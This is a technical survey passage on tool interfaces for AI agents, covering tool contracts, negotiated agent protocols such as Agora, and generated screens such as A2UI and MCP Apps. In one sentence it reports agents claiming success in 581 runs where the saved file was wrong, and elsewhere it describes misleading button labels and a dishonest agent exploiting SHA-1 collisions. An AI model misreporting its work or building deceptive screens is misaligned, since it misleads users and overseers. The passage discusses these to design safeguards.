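The schemas reduced invalid calls by almost a third, but semantic misuse more than tripled. Part of that increase comes from how the study counts errors, since only valid calls can count as semantic misuse. A pointless call with a formatting error counts as interface misuse, but once a schema helps the model fix the format, the same call counts as semantic misuse. The two kinds of misuse together rose slightly, from 6.32 to 6.75 per run. The step limits average seven, so the model wasted nearly every step.

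Better error messages made no measurable difference. Because the model solved no tasks, the study can't show whether schemas improve success, and we can infer little about current agents from such a small model. The study's distinction between the two kinds of misuse is still useful. A call to `refund` with the right types but the wrong order number would pass any schema check.

### Checks before and after a call

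Preconditions and postconditions can catch some of these calls. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) enforces them while an agent works. It keeps a record S of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. For the shop, S might contain `refund_due = 5000`. Every tool t has a precondition Pₜ that S must satisfy and a postcondition Qₜ that the tool's result must satisfy.

A ranking model first gives each candidate tool a probability p(t). ToolGate sets this to zero for every tool whose precondition fails and rescales the rest:

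p*(t) = p(t) · 1[S ⊨ Pₜ] / Σ p(t′) · 1[S ⊨ Pₜ′].

Here 1[S ⊨ Pₜ] is 1 if the precondition holds in S and 0 otherwise. Suppose three tools have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and S lacks a fact the first tool needs. The other two then get 0.6 and 0.4. ToolGate picks a tool from this distribution, runs it and checks the result against Qₜ. ToolGate updates S if the result passes; otherwise it discards the result and leaves S unchanged.

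GPT-5.2 with ToolGate solved an average of 57.0% of tasks across three groups from MCP-Universe, a benchmark with realistic tools, compared with 51.5% for the best rival method. Removing the checks on whether a call is allowed (preconditions) lowered ToolGate's score to 52.5%, while removing the checks on its results (postconditions) lowered it more, to 46.2%. Removing both lowered it to 37.6%.

ToolGate rejected 29.4% of calls on this benchmark, 17.6% before execution and 11.8% afterwards. The most common reasons were invented values (8.4%) and empty results (6.3%). Schema or format violations made up only 5.1%, so an ordinary schema check would have missed most of what ToolGate rejected. The rejection rate doesn't show how many of the rejected calls would have been useful, although the higher success rate suggests that the checks did more good than harm. The paper's conclusion presents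 ToolGate as a method for evaluating models, while the rest of the paper describes a system for executing tools, and this inconsistency is a reason to wait for an independent replication.

A check after execution can't undo what the tool has done. Suppose `refund` pays the customer but returns a badly formatted receipt. ToolGate would discard the receipt and leave `refund_due = 5000` in its record, so the agent could pay again. Discarding a bad result is safe for a search tool, but for a payment tool it is safe only if the repeated call carries the same idempotency key as the first.

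### Learning contracts from evidence

An agent may have access to hundreds of tools, so writing these contracts by hand could take a lot of work. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a language model to infer them instead. For each tool, the model lists the facts the tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk level and, optionally, a cost. The model may be given only the tool's name, or also its schema, documentation and traces of past runs, which record the state before and after each call.

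Models recovered almost all preconditions from schemas and documentation alone, but they missed some effects. For example, the documentation for a calendar search described its output as a list of events, and several models wrote that in the contract. They left out the identifier of a particular event, which the search also supplied and the next tool needed. A trace shows this effect because the identifier is absent before the call and present afterwards.

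To see whether such errors matter, Babu and Iyer used the contracts to hide every tool that didn't fit the next step. Contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation left the correct tool visible in 84.1% of 283 steps. With traces, the figure was 100%. They then ran four models on 102 calendar, email and file tasks, with a registry of 100 tools:

| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
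|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| Five chosen by keyword | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| Those that fit a hand-written contract | 99.0% | 2,532 |
| Those that fit a learned contract | 98.0% | 2,528 |

Hiding tools reduces the ambiguity of overlapping names, because the agent never has to choose between near-duplicates. With either kind of contract, the filter showed the agent an average of one tool per step, which left it little to choose. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the tools were synthetic, their execution was simulated, and the traces came mainly from correct solutions to benchmark tasks. A real registry would contain tools with few traces or with traces full of errors.

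For a payment tool, the risk labels are a more serious weakness. The models assigned the right risk level only 67% of the time on average when given schemas or documentation as evidence. Babu and Iyer recommend human review for tools that send, delete or change things.

A learned contract also describes what a tool has done, which may differ from what it should do. If every trace of `refund` comes from a version that pays a hundredth of the amount due, a model may still infer that the tool produces a completed refund. The contracts in this study name facts but not amounts of money, so they couldn't express the error.

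### Building an interface from existing software

Agents often need to operate software that offers them no suitable tools. In *A Decade in a Day* (October 2026), Wu, Tao and Guo began by examining which interface features help agents. They had two models do the same tasks in successive releases of six desktop applications, using the functions that each release offers to programmers. In all 12 combinations of model and application, the model scored higher with the newest release than with the oldest. In QGIS, a mapping program, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 33% with the oldest release and 65% with the newest.

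One reason was that newer releases described their functions better and offered operations closer to what users want. In one QGIS task, an agent had to build eleven value ranges by hand in the old release and failed after 33 turns. In the new release, one function created the ranges from a single width, and the agent finished in 11 turns.

No release fully solved the problem of checking results. Wu and colleagues found 581 runs in which an agent reported success although the saved file was wrong. QGIS, for instance, has a function that sets the angle of a fill pattern but none that reads it, so an agent can change the pattern but has no simple way to see what it changed.

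Their system, ANIS, generates a new interface in several steps:

1. It collects possible operations from the running application, including its menus and its internal objects.
2. A language model writes a call for each operation, and ANIS runs it.
3. ANIS saves and reopens the file. It keeps an operation that changes something only if the change is still there.
4. Each surviving operation becomes a command with a description of its arguments, permitted values and an example. Where possible, ANIS pairs a command that sets a property with one that reads it.
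5. If agents use the same sequence of commands in at least three requests with a shared goal, ANIS can combine the sequence into one command. Before release, it repeats the sequence on a clean file and checks the saved result.

Wu and colleagues compared the result with the applications' own programming functions on 368 tasks in eight applications. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, success rose from 68.5% to 72.3%, and to 74.5% with the combined commands. Token use fell by about three quarters. When they told agents not to use the reading commands, success dropped from 72.3% to 60.3%, which suggests that agents benefit considerably from inspecting their own work.

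The gains weren't uniform. In FreeCAD, a design program, success fell from 96.8% to 77.4%. Many FreeCAD operations work only after particular earlier steps. ANIS couldn't reproduce these operations in isolation and left some out, so its check is incomplete. CLI-Anything, another interface generator, solved only 17.4% of tasks, and missing commands explained 98.7% of its failures.

The check shows that a command made a real change, one that survives saving and reopening, but not that it made the change its name describes. The success rates are also a generous measure of predictability, because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

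### When the description and the code drift apart

A correct description can become false even when the function's code hasn't changed. Suppose the shop's payment provider switches from cents to euros and nobody updates `refund`. The schema still accepts 5000 as a valid integer, but the service now treats it as 5,000 euros.

Wang and colleagues' survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show how many mismatches arose this way and how many descriptions were wrong from the start. They call for a study that follows descriptions over time.

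Generating the schema and the prose from one contract, as Sigdel and Baral did, keeps them consistent with each other but doesn't ensure that they match the code. The shop therefore has to test the contract again whenever the tool or a service behind it changes. Checking the postcondition on the payment records in a test account would expose the switch to euros before any customer received 5,000 euros. If the shop deliberately changes what a tool means, it should give the tool a new name or version, because other agents may have stored calls that rely on the old meaning.

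ANIS draws its commands from the installed release of an application, so it does not rely on outdated manuals. A new release could still change what a command does. Generating an interface takes 17 to 36 hours per application, so repeating the whole process after every small update would be slow.

### Comparing independent implementations

Two readings of an ambiguous description differ on at least one input, so you can test for ambiguity directly by giving the description to several implementers who can't see each other's code, running their programs on the same inputs and looking for differences.

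*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) uses language models to suggest which passages in mobile-network standards are ambiguous, then tests how two independently built programs, OAI and srsRAN, handle them. The programs behaved differently, and OAI tended to accept outdated items and carry on. In one case, an attacker could exploit this to have messages for one device delivered to another.

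The same idea works for workflows. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) generates several process models from one description, simulates them and traces any differences back to the wording. The method can miss an ambiguity that affects only inputs the simulation doesn't cover.

An agent that writes a tool can cheaply ask a model for 20 implementations. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, group such programs by behaviour and measure their disagreement as semantic entropy,

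SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of programs in group c. If all programs behave alike, SE is zero. Their system, SpecFix, picks the group that best fits any examples in the description and then rewrites the text to favour that reading. It changed about 24% of the descriptions in two standard benchmarks and raised the overall share of correct programs by 4.3 percentage points. Rewrites based on one model also helped other models, which matters when one agent writes a tool and another calls it. Where a description has no examples, however, SpecFix can only reinforce the model's most common reading, which may not be what the shop wants.

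Zero entropy doesn't prove that a description is clear, because samples from one model often share a misreading. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) cites work by Richter and Papadakis in which models settled on a single wrong reading in 3% of the tasks on an easy benchmark and in 18% to 32% on a harder one. Sampling from different models helps. Mitsui reports that on Orchid, a set of ambiguous programming tasks, pairs of programs from different models differed on 57% of inputs, compared with 28% for pairs from the same model.

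Mitsui's own method deliberately looks for places where implementers could disagree. A model first lists the questions that a description leaves open. For each question, it writes two throwaway programs that differ only in the answer, and the method keeps an input only if the two programs give different results on it. A person then chooses between the two results. Mitsui calls the record of the question, the input and the chosen result a decision pin. It later serves as an instruction to the generator and as a test of its code.

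On 40 tasks with one deliberately open question each, the method found a separating input for 92.5% of the questions and produced a pin that captured the intended decision for 85% with one model and 90% with another. All 210 programs that models wrote under a pin gave the chosen result on the pinned input. A prose rule worked just as well if it stated exactly which cases it covered. When a rule left its scope open, models sometimes extended it too far, and in one case this overturned another recorded decision. Models asked to compare the two rules missed the conflict in all five attempts, but rerunning the pinned input revealed it.

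Ordinary tests often miss ambiguity in a requirement. Of 600 test suites that three models wrote for these tasks, 42.7% contained no test that could tell the two readings apart. A model asked to review the requirement raised the open question in all 30 trials, but its reviews contained a median of seven points, most of them about something else. Yang and colleagues similarly found that models can often detect that a requirement is ambiguous but have trouble locating the ambiguity.

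It also helps if the reviewer starts without the code. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), agents checked programs that other agents had written. When they worked from the specification alone, they asked in three of five runs whether the key that guards against repeated requests could be empty, a point the researchers had deliberately left open. Agents that checked only with the implementation in view never asked. The specification-first agents also raised many false alarms, and a release rule based on their unfiltered evidence blocked a correct program in 13 of 15 cases.

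The shop could decide what a second identical call to `refund` should do by comparing two throwaway versions of the tool. One pays again, and the other returns the first result. After two calls for 50 euros with the same key, the customer has received 100 euros from the first version or 50 from the second. The shop manager chooses 50, and the shop uses the same two calls to test that every later version refunds only 50 euros in total.

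## Message formats that agents agree between themselves

In the last example, a shop manager decided what a second identical call to `refund` should do. When two agents work out their own message format, they may have no manager to ask. They propose the fields, agree on a description and write the code that handles the messages, and a person may never see any of it.

### How Agora works

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for this called Agora. It is a "meta protocol", a small set of rules that agents use to agree on other protocols. In one demonstration, an agent that manages bookings for guided tours in London needs forecasts from a weather agent.

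1. **Conversation.** The tour agent asks in English for the forecast on a certain date, and the weather agent answers in English. Both sides have to run a language model for every exchange, which costs money.
2. **Negotiation.** After a number of such exchanges, the tour agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable protocol. If it doesn't, the two agents discuss a new one in natural language.
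3. **Protocol document.** They write the result down as plain text, with everything another agent needs in order to take part. Here a request has a `location` and a `date`. The reply has a `temperature` in degrees Celsius, `precipitation` in millimetres and a `weatherCondition`, which is sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy.
4. **Content hash.** A hash function turns the document into a short fingerprint, which in practice changes whenever the text does. Each later request carries this hash, at least one address from which to download the document, and the data. A receiver that lacks the document downloads it, checks it against the hash and stores it. The hash also serves as the protocol's name, so no central body has to assign names.
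5. **Routines.** If such requests are frequent, each agent can have its model write a program, or routine, for its own side. After that, messages can pass without any model running. One agent may also use a routine while the other still uses its model.
6. **Return to natural language.** If a routine fails unexpectedly, the agents go back to conversation and can negotiate again.

Agents can share protocol documents with agents they have never dealt with, so both good and bad documents can spread through a network.

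### Versatility, efficiency and portability

Agora is a response to what Marro and colleagues call the Agent Communication Trilemma. A protocol should be versatile (able to carry many kinds of message), efficient (needing few resources to run) and portable (easy for many agents to support), and they argue that no single format does best on all three.

The Open Banking interface uses a fixed set of well-known concepts, so developers can readily support it, but it can only carry banking data. Semantic Web formats can describe almost anything, but programmers have to program the vocabulary into each agent. Natural language is versatile and needs little programming once an agent has a language model, but running the model costs far more than running an ordinary program. Under the Agora protocol, agents use human-written standards for the most common requests where these exist, natural language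 for rare ones, and routines written by models for those in between.

The demonstrations used GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and, in the larger one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so their prices are out of date. In the weather example, negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost 4.3 US cents, compared with 2 cents for one exchange in natural language. The protocol therefore paid for itself by the third use.

In the larger demonstration, which had 100 agents, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 servers offering services such as hotel rooms, taxis and food. An assistant looked for an existing protocol after three exchanges of the same kind with a server, and began negotiating one after five. Some requests led to further requests between servers. For example, a restaurant's agent asked a delivery service for a driver, and the delivery service asked a traffic agent about the roads, although no agent knew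 the whole procedure. The run cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 when all communication was in natural language. Natural-language messages accounted for 54% of Agora's cost, checking whether existing protocols were suitable for 22%, writing routines for 17%, and negotiation for 6%.

Many of the tools, including the taxi tool, were mock-ups, and every task took a single round of communication. Marro and colleagues report costs and eight failed requests, which they trace to Google's Gemini service, but not how often two agents interpreted the same field differently. The trilemma's three properties don't include correctness, so agents could pay customers the wrong sum even when using a protocol that did well on all three.

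### The same text with two readings

Suppose the shop pays its refunds through a company in Zurich. At first the shop's agent writes, "Please refund 50 euros for order A17", and the company's agent does so. After a few refunds, the agents agree on a protocol document with two fields: `order`, which is text, and `amount`, "the sum to refund, in hundredths". The shop's routine turns 50 euros into 5000. The company's routine turns 5000 into 50 Swiss francs. The hashes match because both agents have the same document, but the customer receives the wrong sum.

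The English sentence included the currency, and the new format dropped it. A model that read each request might have detected that the order was in euros, but the routine doesn't check the currency. Agora returns to natural language when a routine fails, which doesn't help here because 5000 is a valid number, the payment goes through and the company confirms it. Since the two currencies are close in value, the error could go unnoticed for months.

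Let x be what the sender means, such as "50 euros for order A17". The sender's routine e encodes x as a message, and the receiver's routine d turns the message back into a meaning. The exchange is correct if

d(e(x)) = x for every x that the agents may need to send.

A matching hash shows that e and d refer to the same text, but not that d reverses e, because different models may have written e and d from different readings of that text.

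The weather protocol has gaps of this kind, even though the tour agent asked for an unambiguous format and later approved the result as one. The document fixes the units but does not specify whether `temperature` is the day's high, its average or the value at noon. It has no value for fog and no reply for a place without a forecast. `location` can be any text, so "London" might mean the city in Ontario. These gaps may be harmless for a tour company, but a similar gap in a payment protocol can cost money.

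A routine can also misread Agora's replies, which have a status and a body. The status is `success` even when the body reports an error that the protocol document provides for. If the Zurich company replies that order A17 doesn't exist, a routine that reads only the status will record a refund that never happened.

Agora also can't fully guarantee that both sides have the same text, because it uses the hash function SHA-1. Researchers showed in 2017 how to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest agent could in principle prepare two versions of a document and give them to different partners. A newer hash function would prevent this. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) notes that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and doesn't define a threat model.

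### Older languages with fixed message types

Software agents exchanged structured messages long before language models existed. The best-known agent languages are KQML, from the early 1990s, and its successor FIPA-ACL. Both build on speech act theory, a philosophical account of how people do things by speaking, such as asking, warning or promising. Each message has a label called a performative, for instance `request` or `inform`, and the language defines what each label means.

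*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for a buyer's agent to ask a shop's agent for a price. In FIPA-ACL, the message carries the performative `request`, so the shop's agent knows what kind of message it is. An agent built on a language model can instead send an ordinary sentence, but the receiver then has to infer the intention and can get it wrong. If the shop's agent writes, "We could refund 50 euros", the Zurich agent might treat a proposal as an instruction and pay. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent protocols, warns that such mistakes can leave agents stuck or working from different assumptions about what they have decided.

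A performative specifies only the type of message. To agree on the content, the older agents needed a shared ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the concepts in a domain and how they relate. An ontology that required a currency for every sum would have prevented the Zurich error. But people had to write and maintain the ontology, and an agent could do little with a message that fell outside it. Bădică and colleagues describe these languages as precise but brittle.

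The two approaches are compatible. Marro and colleagues allow descriptions of existing protocols to serve as protocol documents, so two Agora agents could adopt FIPA's message types and negotiate only the content. It is unclear whether many developers would support Agora. In August 2025, Bădică and colleagues judged such proposals to be at a very early stage and noted that FIPA's attempt at standardisation had failed.

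### What current protocols fix and leave open

Yuan and colleagues compare 18 protocols on three layers: whether messages arrive, whether the receiver can parse them, and whether both sides mean the same thing. Most do fairly well on the first two, but few have much support for the third. In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) examine when developers or agents settle the message format in nine protocols. Two have a single preset format, five allow several preset formats, and only Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) let agents negotiate new ones at run time.

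| Protocol | What it connects | Message formats, from Sander and colleagues | Support for clarifying questions, from Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| agents.json | Agents and existing web services | One preset | Little or none |
| MCP | Agents and tools | Several preset | Little or none |
| A2A | Agents of different organisations | Several preset | Explicit |
| LMOS | Agents, and agents with tools | Several preset | Partial |
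| ANP | Agents across the open internet | Negotiated at run time | Little or none |
| Agora | Agents built on different models | Negotiated at run time | Explicit |

MCP, the tool standard from the previous section, leaves interpretation to the agents by design. In A2A, which Google introduced, an agent can clarify an ambiguous request before acting, for example by asking which Springfield a flight should go to.

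ANP has three layers. The first handles identity and encryption. In the second, the meta-protocol layer, agents negotiate how to communicate, and they may choose an existing protocol such as Agora or generate a new format. The third covers how agents find each other, describe what they can do and carry out tasks. ANP also lets agents link the terms in their messages to published vocabularies such as schema.org. If the Zurich agents had linked `amount` to a definition that requires a currency, the shop's routine would have had to supply one. ANP shows that letting agents negotiate a format doesn't by itself give them a procedure for clearing up misunderstandings.

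The ratings in the last column are Yuan and colleagues' interpretation of the specifications, and their rating for Agora seems generous. They credit Agora with including retry advice in error messages and with describing each task's purpose and success conditions. Agora's 2024 specification requires neither, although agents could write both into a protocol document.

Sander and colleagues argue that run-time negotiation severely reduces efficiency because it takes time and tokens. They didn't measure this, and Agora's demonstration suggests that the effect depends on how often a request is repeated. Finding, negotiating and programming protocols made up about 45% of the total cost in that demonstration, yet the total was about a fifth of what natural language cost. Negotiation is probably a waste for a request that occurs only once.

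### Safeguards for negotiated formats

The most direct safeguard is to ask for clarification. Yuan and colleagues propose that when a translation between two formats is ambiguous or loses information, the system should ask a question or pass the case to a person. The same rule could apply when agents move from English to a structured format. Comparing "refund 50 euros" with `amount: 5000` would show that the currency is missing. But someone has to make the comparison, and agents that each think the format is clear have no reason to ask.

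Versioning protects an agreement against later changes. Under Agora, any edit to a document produces a new hash, so neither side can quietly alter the agreed text. But two hashes don't show which document is newer, or whether a routine for one can handle messages written for the other. Yuan and colleagues criticise many agent protocols for lacking version numbers and rules for extensions. They also describe "schema drift", in which a field such as a user's ID silently changes from a number to text. A hash can't detect this if the code or a service behind it changes but the document doesn't.

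A test exchange before the first real payment could reveal that the agents interpret a message differently, but only if it checks more than the messages. If the shop sends 5000 and the company replies that it has refunded 5000, the test passes without catching the error. The agents would have to make a refund in a test account and check the statement, which shows the amount in francs.

The Predict and Explain Protocol (PXP), another protocol in Yuan and colleagues' survey, structures conversations between a person and a language model. Each message contains a prediction and an explanation, and the receiver compares both with its own before it ratifies, refutes, revises or rejects. Two payment agents could similarly discover that they are using different currencies by comparing their predictions of what will appear on the customer's bank statement, since one would predict 50 euros and the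 other 50 francs.

Verification continues after the agents adopt the format. Yuan and colleagues propose giving each operation preconditions and postconditions that cover units and identities, and having a checker test every plan and result against them. For the refund, the checker would compare the currency and amount in the payment record with those in the order. This would catch the error on the first refund, though possibly only after the money had moved.

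The evidence for these safeguards is thin. Marro et al. measured the savings from negotiated formats but did not test whether any safeguard reduces misreadings. Yuan et al. and Sander et al. compared specifications and ran no experiments. Anbiaee et al. ran an experiment, but it was on MCP and measured how often an agent runs a tool from the wrong provider.

The closest measurements come from programming, where Mitsui's search for inputs that distinguish two readings of a description usually succeeded. The same search might well work for protocol documents, since they are also descriptions from which separate parties write code. However, a person still has to choose the right reading. Two agents could discover that one means euros and the other francs and still not know which is right. For order A17, the shop's sales record would show the right currency. If the agents were negotiating a fee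 that nobody had yet agreed, the shop and the company would have to decide.

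## Generated screens: component catalogues and free code

The customer may have to approve a refund before the shop pays it. The agent can generate a screen for this, with the amount, a short explanation and a button.

An agent can get such a screen in three ways. A model can write a complete page in HTML and JavaScript, the languages of ordinary websites. With MCP Apps, an extension of the MCP tool standard, a tool's developer declares a page in advance, and the chat application shows it in an isolated frame when the agent calls the tool. With A2UI, a format Google published in December 2025, the model sends only data, which may name only components that the application's developers have approved.

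| | Free code | MCP Apps | A2UI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the page's code | The model, for each request | The tool's developer, in advance | The application's developers |
| What the model supplies in the conversation | Everything | A tool call, whose inputs and results fill the page | Components, their arrangement, text and values |
| Main safeguard | Whatever the application adds | Inspection beforehand, isolation, a list of permitted domains | Validation against a catalogue |
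| Possible screens | Almost any | Those that a developer has declared | Arrangements of approved components |

### Pages written from scratch

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a free-code system from Google. The model can search the web and generate images, and it follows long instructions that include examples and tips for avoiding common errors. Small programs then repair some of the remaining faults, and the user's browser displays the page without further changes. When a user asked for an in-depth explanation of fractals, the system built a page with a dimension calculator and two linked drawings that responded to the mouse. A library of ready-made components is unlikely to contain features like these.

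For a refund form, the same freedom is a risk because the generated page could imitate the shop's own payment dialog or send the customer's bank details to another server. The repair programs fix faults in the page but don't limit what it can do, so the application has to restrict the generated code's permissions separately.

### MCP Apps: pages declared in advance

MCP Apps became the first official MCP extension in January 2026, when Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* (2026) described it as ready for production. The January specification is the stable version, and Model Context Protocol's *@modelcontextprotocol/ext-apps*, the documentation of its software kit, also lists a draft in development. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* explains how a page reaches the user. For the refund form, it would work like this:

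1. **Declaration.** When the shop's server registers its refund tool, it links the tool to a page, say `ui://shop/refund`. The chat application, known as the host, can download and inspect the page before any customer sees it.
2. **Isolation.** When the agent calls the tool, the host opens the page in a sandboxed iframe, a frame that cuts it off from the rest of the application. The page can't read the host's contents, cookies or stored data.
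3. **Data.** The page reports that it is ready, and the host sends it the tool's inputs and results.
4. **Interaction.** The customer presses a button, and the page asks the host to call another tool. All such requests go through one message channel, which the host can log.
5. **Network access.** The server lists the domains that the page needs, and the host blocks all others. If the list is empty, the page can't make any external connections.

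If a generating agent writes the page, the shop can review and freeze it like any other program, but the agent can then no longer invent a new layout during a conversation.

Inspection covers the page but not the data that fills it later. The page is also a program, so it could work as expected during the review and show something else for certain orders. The domain list stops it from sending data to undeclared servers, but it can still send data to a declared server, or to its own MCP server through a tool call.

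A developer can also hide a tool from the model so that only the page can call it. This keeps refresh buttons and similar controls out of the model's context. But if the payment tool were hidden, the customer could accept a refund without the payment appearing in that context, and the agent might offer the same refund again. To prevent this, the page would have to report the payment to the model, which the extension allows.

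Hosts that don't support MCP Apps show text instead, so a model could tell a customer to press a button that isn't there. The instructions for the nanohub-mcp server toolkit, *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)*, address this problem. If the host can't display the page, the tool returns `ui_not_available` with an instruction to the model not to claim that the page is visible.

### One A2UI message, from prompt to button

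A2UI (2025) lists version 1.0 as a release candidate and recommends version 0.9.1 for production. Both versions depend on a catalogue, which A2UI's *Catalogs* describes as a contract between the agent and the program that draws the screen. The catalogue contains component schemas, function definitions and instructions for the model. The basic catalogue has 18 components, including text, buttons and date fields, and 14 functions for tasks such as formatting a date. An application can replace it with its own catalogue.

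In version 1.0, the refund form takes this route:

1. The shop's app sends the agent a list of the catalogues it supports.
2. Software on the agent's side adds the chosen catalogue's schemas and instructions to the model's prompt.
3. The model writes a `createSurface` message. It names the catalogue and lists a column, two pieces of text and a button. Each component has an ID, and the column refers to its contents by ID, which makes the list easy for a model to write piece by piece.
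4. The agent's software validates the message against the catalogue. A component called `RefundWizard` would fail if the catalogue doesn't contain one, and so would a button without a required field.
5. The app receives the message and matches each component to its own native version. The button on the screen therefore looks and works like every other button in the app.
6. The customer presses the button. The app sends the agent the name of the action, the button's ID, the time and any attached data, such as the order number.

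With A2UI, the agent never sends HTML or scripts. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) gives security as one reason and says that this leaves the app with more control over styling and the agent with less.

Likewise, the agent can only name functions that the developers wrote. In version 0.9.1, these all run inside the app when something on the screen triggers them. Version 1.0 also lets the agent call some functions directly, so the catalogue must state who may call each one. For example, the function that opens a web address runs only in response to a user's action, and the app must reject calls to it from the agent.

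Validation applies to one message at a time. Under A2UI's *v1.0 A2A Extension*, which carries these messages over the A2A agent protocol, an app that receives an invalid message should log the error and must continue with the remaining messages. Suppose one message draws the "Accept refund" button and the next adds the condition that the customer must return the goods. If the second message is invalid, the customer can accept without seeing the condition. The agent can prevent this by putting both in one message, because the app applies each message completely or not at all.

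Developers can also weaken the check. Genkit's *Generative UI (A2UI)* documents three settings for a toolkit that produces A2UI messages. The default logs an invalid message and drops it, "strict" raises an error, and "off" skips the check. For a payment form, "strict" seems the best choice.

### Valid screens that mislead

A message can pass every check in A2UI and still mislead the customer. In A2UI's restaurant example, a button labelled "Confirm" triggers the action `confirm_booking`. The label and the action are separate fields, so if the model labelled the button "Check availability" and left the action unchanged, the message would still be valid.

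The refund form could go wrong in several similar ways:

- **A misleading label.** The button reads "See my options", but pressing it accepts the refund.
- **A premature result.** The screen shows "Confirmed" when the agent has only proposed the refund. The schema requires text here, and "Confirmed" is text. A contract of the kind Song proposes would forbid this, because an agent with no payment result may not treat the payment as settled.
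- **A wrong amount.** The catalogue's function for formatting money requires a currency, so the agent can't leave it out. If the agent passes 5000, meaning cents, the customer sees 5,000 euros.
- **Two labels.** A component can carry a separate label for screen readers. A blind customer might hear "Cancel" where a sighted customer reads "Accept".

The app's code may also not match the catalogue. The sample catalogue in A2UI's documentation includes a flight card with the fare "in the booking currency", but the sample code puts a dollar sign in front of every fare, so a ticket for 30,000 yen would appear as $30000.00. This is only teaching material, but it shows that developers can introduce the same kind of ambiguity they hope to keep out of the model's output.

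The shop can reduce these risks with a narrower component. The agent would name a `RefundForm` and supply only the case number, rather than assembling a form from text and buttons. The app would then look up the amount and currency in its own records, choose the button's label, and show "Proposed" until the payment service returned `paid`. The agent could no longer explain an unusual refund inside the form. If the catalogue also offers ordinary text, the agent could still write "Pressing the button doesn't commit you to anything" directly above the form. Version 1.0 lets a catalogue restrict which components may contain which others, but this doesn't ensure that the text is true.

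MCP Apps and free pages have the same weakness, but with MCP Apps a reviewer can read the fixed labels in advance. For a form whose wording rarely changes, a declared page may therefore be more predictable than one an agent assembles from A2UI's basic catalogue.

### What users gain from free pages

Leviathan and colleagues tested free generation on 100 requests from a public website for comparing chatbots, leaving out eight. Two people rated each pair of results. They preferred the generated page to markdown (plain text with headings, lists and tables) in 82.8% of cases and the markdown in 13.9%. Against websites that professional developers built for the same requests, the generated pages won 35.3% of comparisons and lost 50%, with the rest tied.

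Raters saw finished pages, so the waiting time didn't affect their judgement. Generation often takes a minute or two, although a user can start on a partly drawn page in about half that time. The paper also lists occasional code errors as a limitation. In its tests, Gemini 3 produced no errors on these requests, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash produced errors on 29% of the requests.

The 82.8% figure comes from a comparison with formatted text, so it doesn't measure how much benefit would be lost by using a component catalogue instead of free code. Leviathan and colleagues mention systems that fill in ready-made widgets but didn't include one in the comparison. A catalogue with good charts and forms might provide much of the same benefit for common requests, but very little for the fractal page.

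*Portal UX Agent* (Li, Jiang and Selvaraj, 2025) comes closer to the missing comparison. A model writes a plan that names a page template and a set of approved components. If the plan fits the schema, an ordinary program assembles the page, so the same plan always gives the same page. The paper reports that free code failed more often and varied more, but gives no figures. Without them, the system's average score of 4.42, which comes partly from a model acting as judge, can't show how much the restriction helped or hurt.

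The paper reports that the system sometimes replaced a specialised chart with a generic one and left out small pieces of text. These errors may not matter much on a dashboard, but the small text on a refund form may contain the refund conditions.

### Shorter output that takes as long to generate

*Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (Huang, October 2026) tested whether models produce animated explanations faster and more reliably in a declarative format than in free code. Developers might expect this because the model writes less and has fewer ways to go wrong. In Huang's format, a model describes a timeline, some objects and the formulas that move them, and a fixed program plays the result. Models also wrote the same animations as free code, in HTML and JavaScript.

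The 20 tasks, such as animating a pendulum or a binary search, came from physics, algorithms, network protocols, machine learning and probability. Three Claude models and the smaller open model Qwen3-14B attempted each task three times in each format. If the result didn't run, the model received the error messages and could repair it once. A program then changed the animation's settings and compared its values over time with the correct ones.

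| Model and format | Median tokens in the answer | Median tokens including reasoning | Median seconds | Passed all tests after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, free code | 2,795 | 2,806 | 21.1 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, declarative | 2,043 | 2,472 | 20.7 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, free code | 2,558 | 2,595 | 13.6 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, declarative | 1,822 | 2,886 | 18.4 | 90% |
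| Claude Haiku 5.5, free code | 2,926 | 5,538 | 21.6 | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, declarative | 1,706 | 6,504 | 28.0 | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B, free code | 1,559 | 4,655 | 103.7 | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B, declarative | 906 | 4,513 | 95.0 | 17% |

The declarative answers were 25–48% shorter, but no model finished significantly faster. Hidden reasoning, the tokens a model generates before its answer, offset most of the saving. Opus reasoned before 9 of its 60 free pages and 51 of its 60 declarative animations. Qwen reasoned at length in both formats, so a shorter answer saved it little time. With reasoning switched off, Qwen took 18 seconds for the declarative version and 29 for the free one, but only 3% of those declarative animations passed every test.

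The differences in correctness were small and not statistically significant for the Claude models, but Qwen's was large and significant. Many of Qwen's errors came from writing ordinary JavaScript or Python in a language that only looked similar. The Claude models made some of the same mistakes in that language, but all 180 of their free pages ran at the first attempt.

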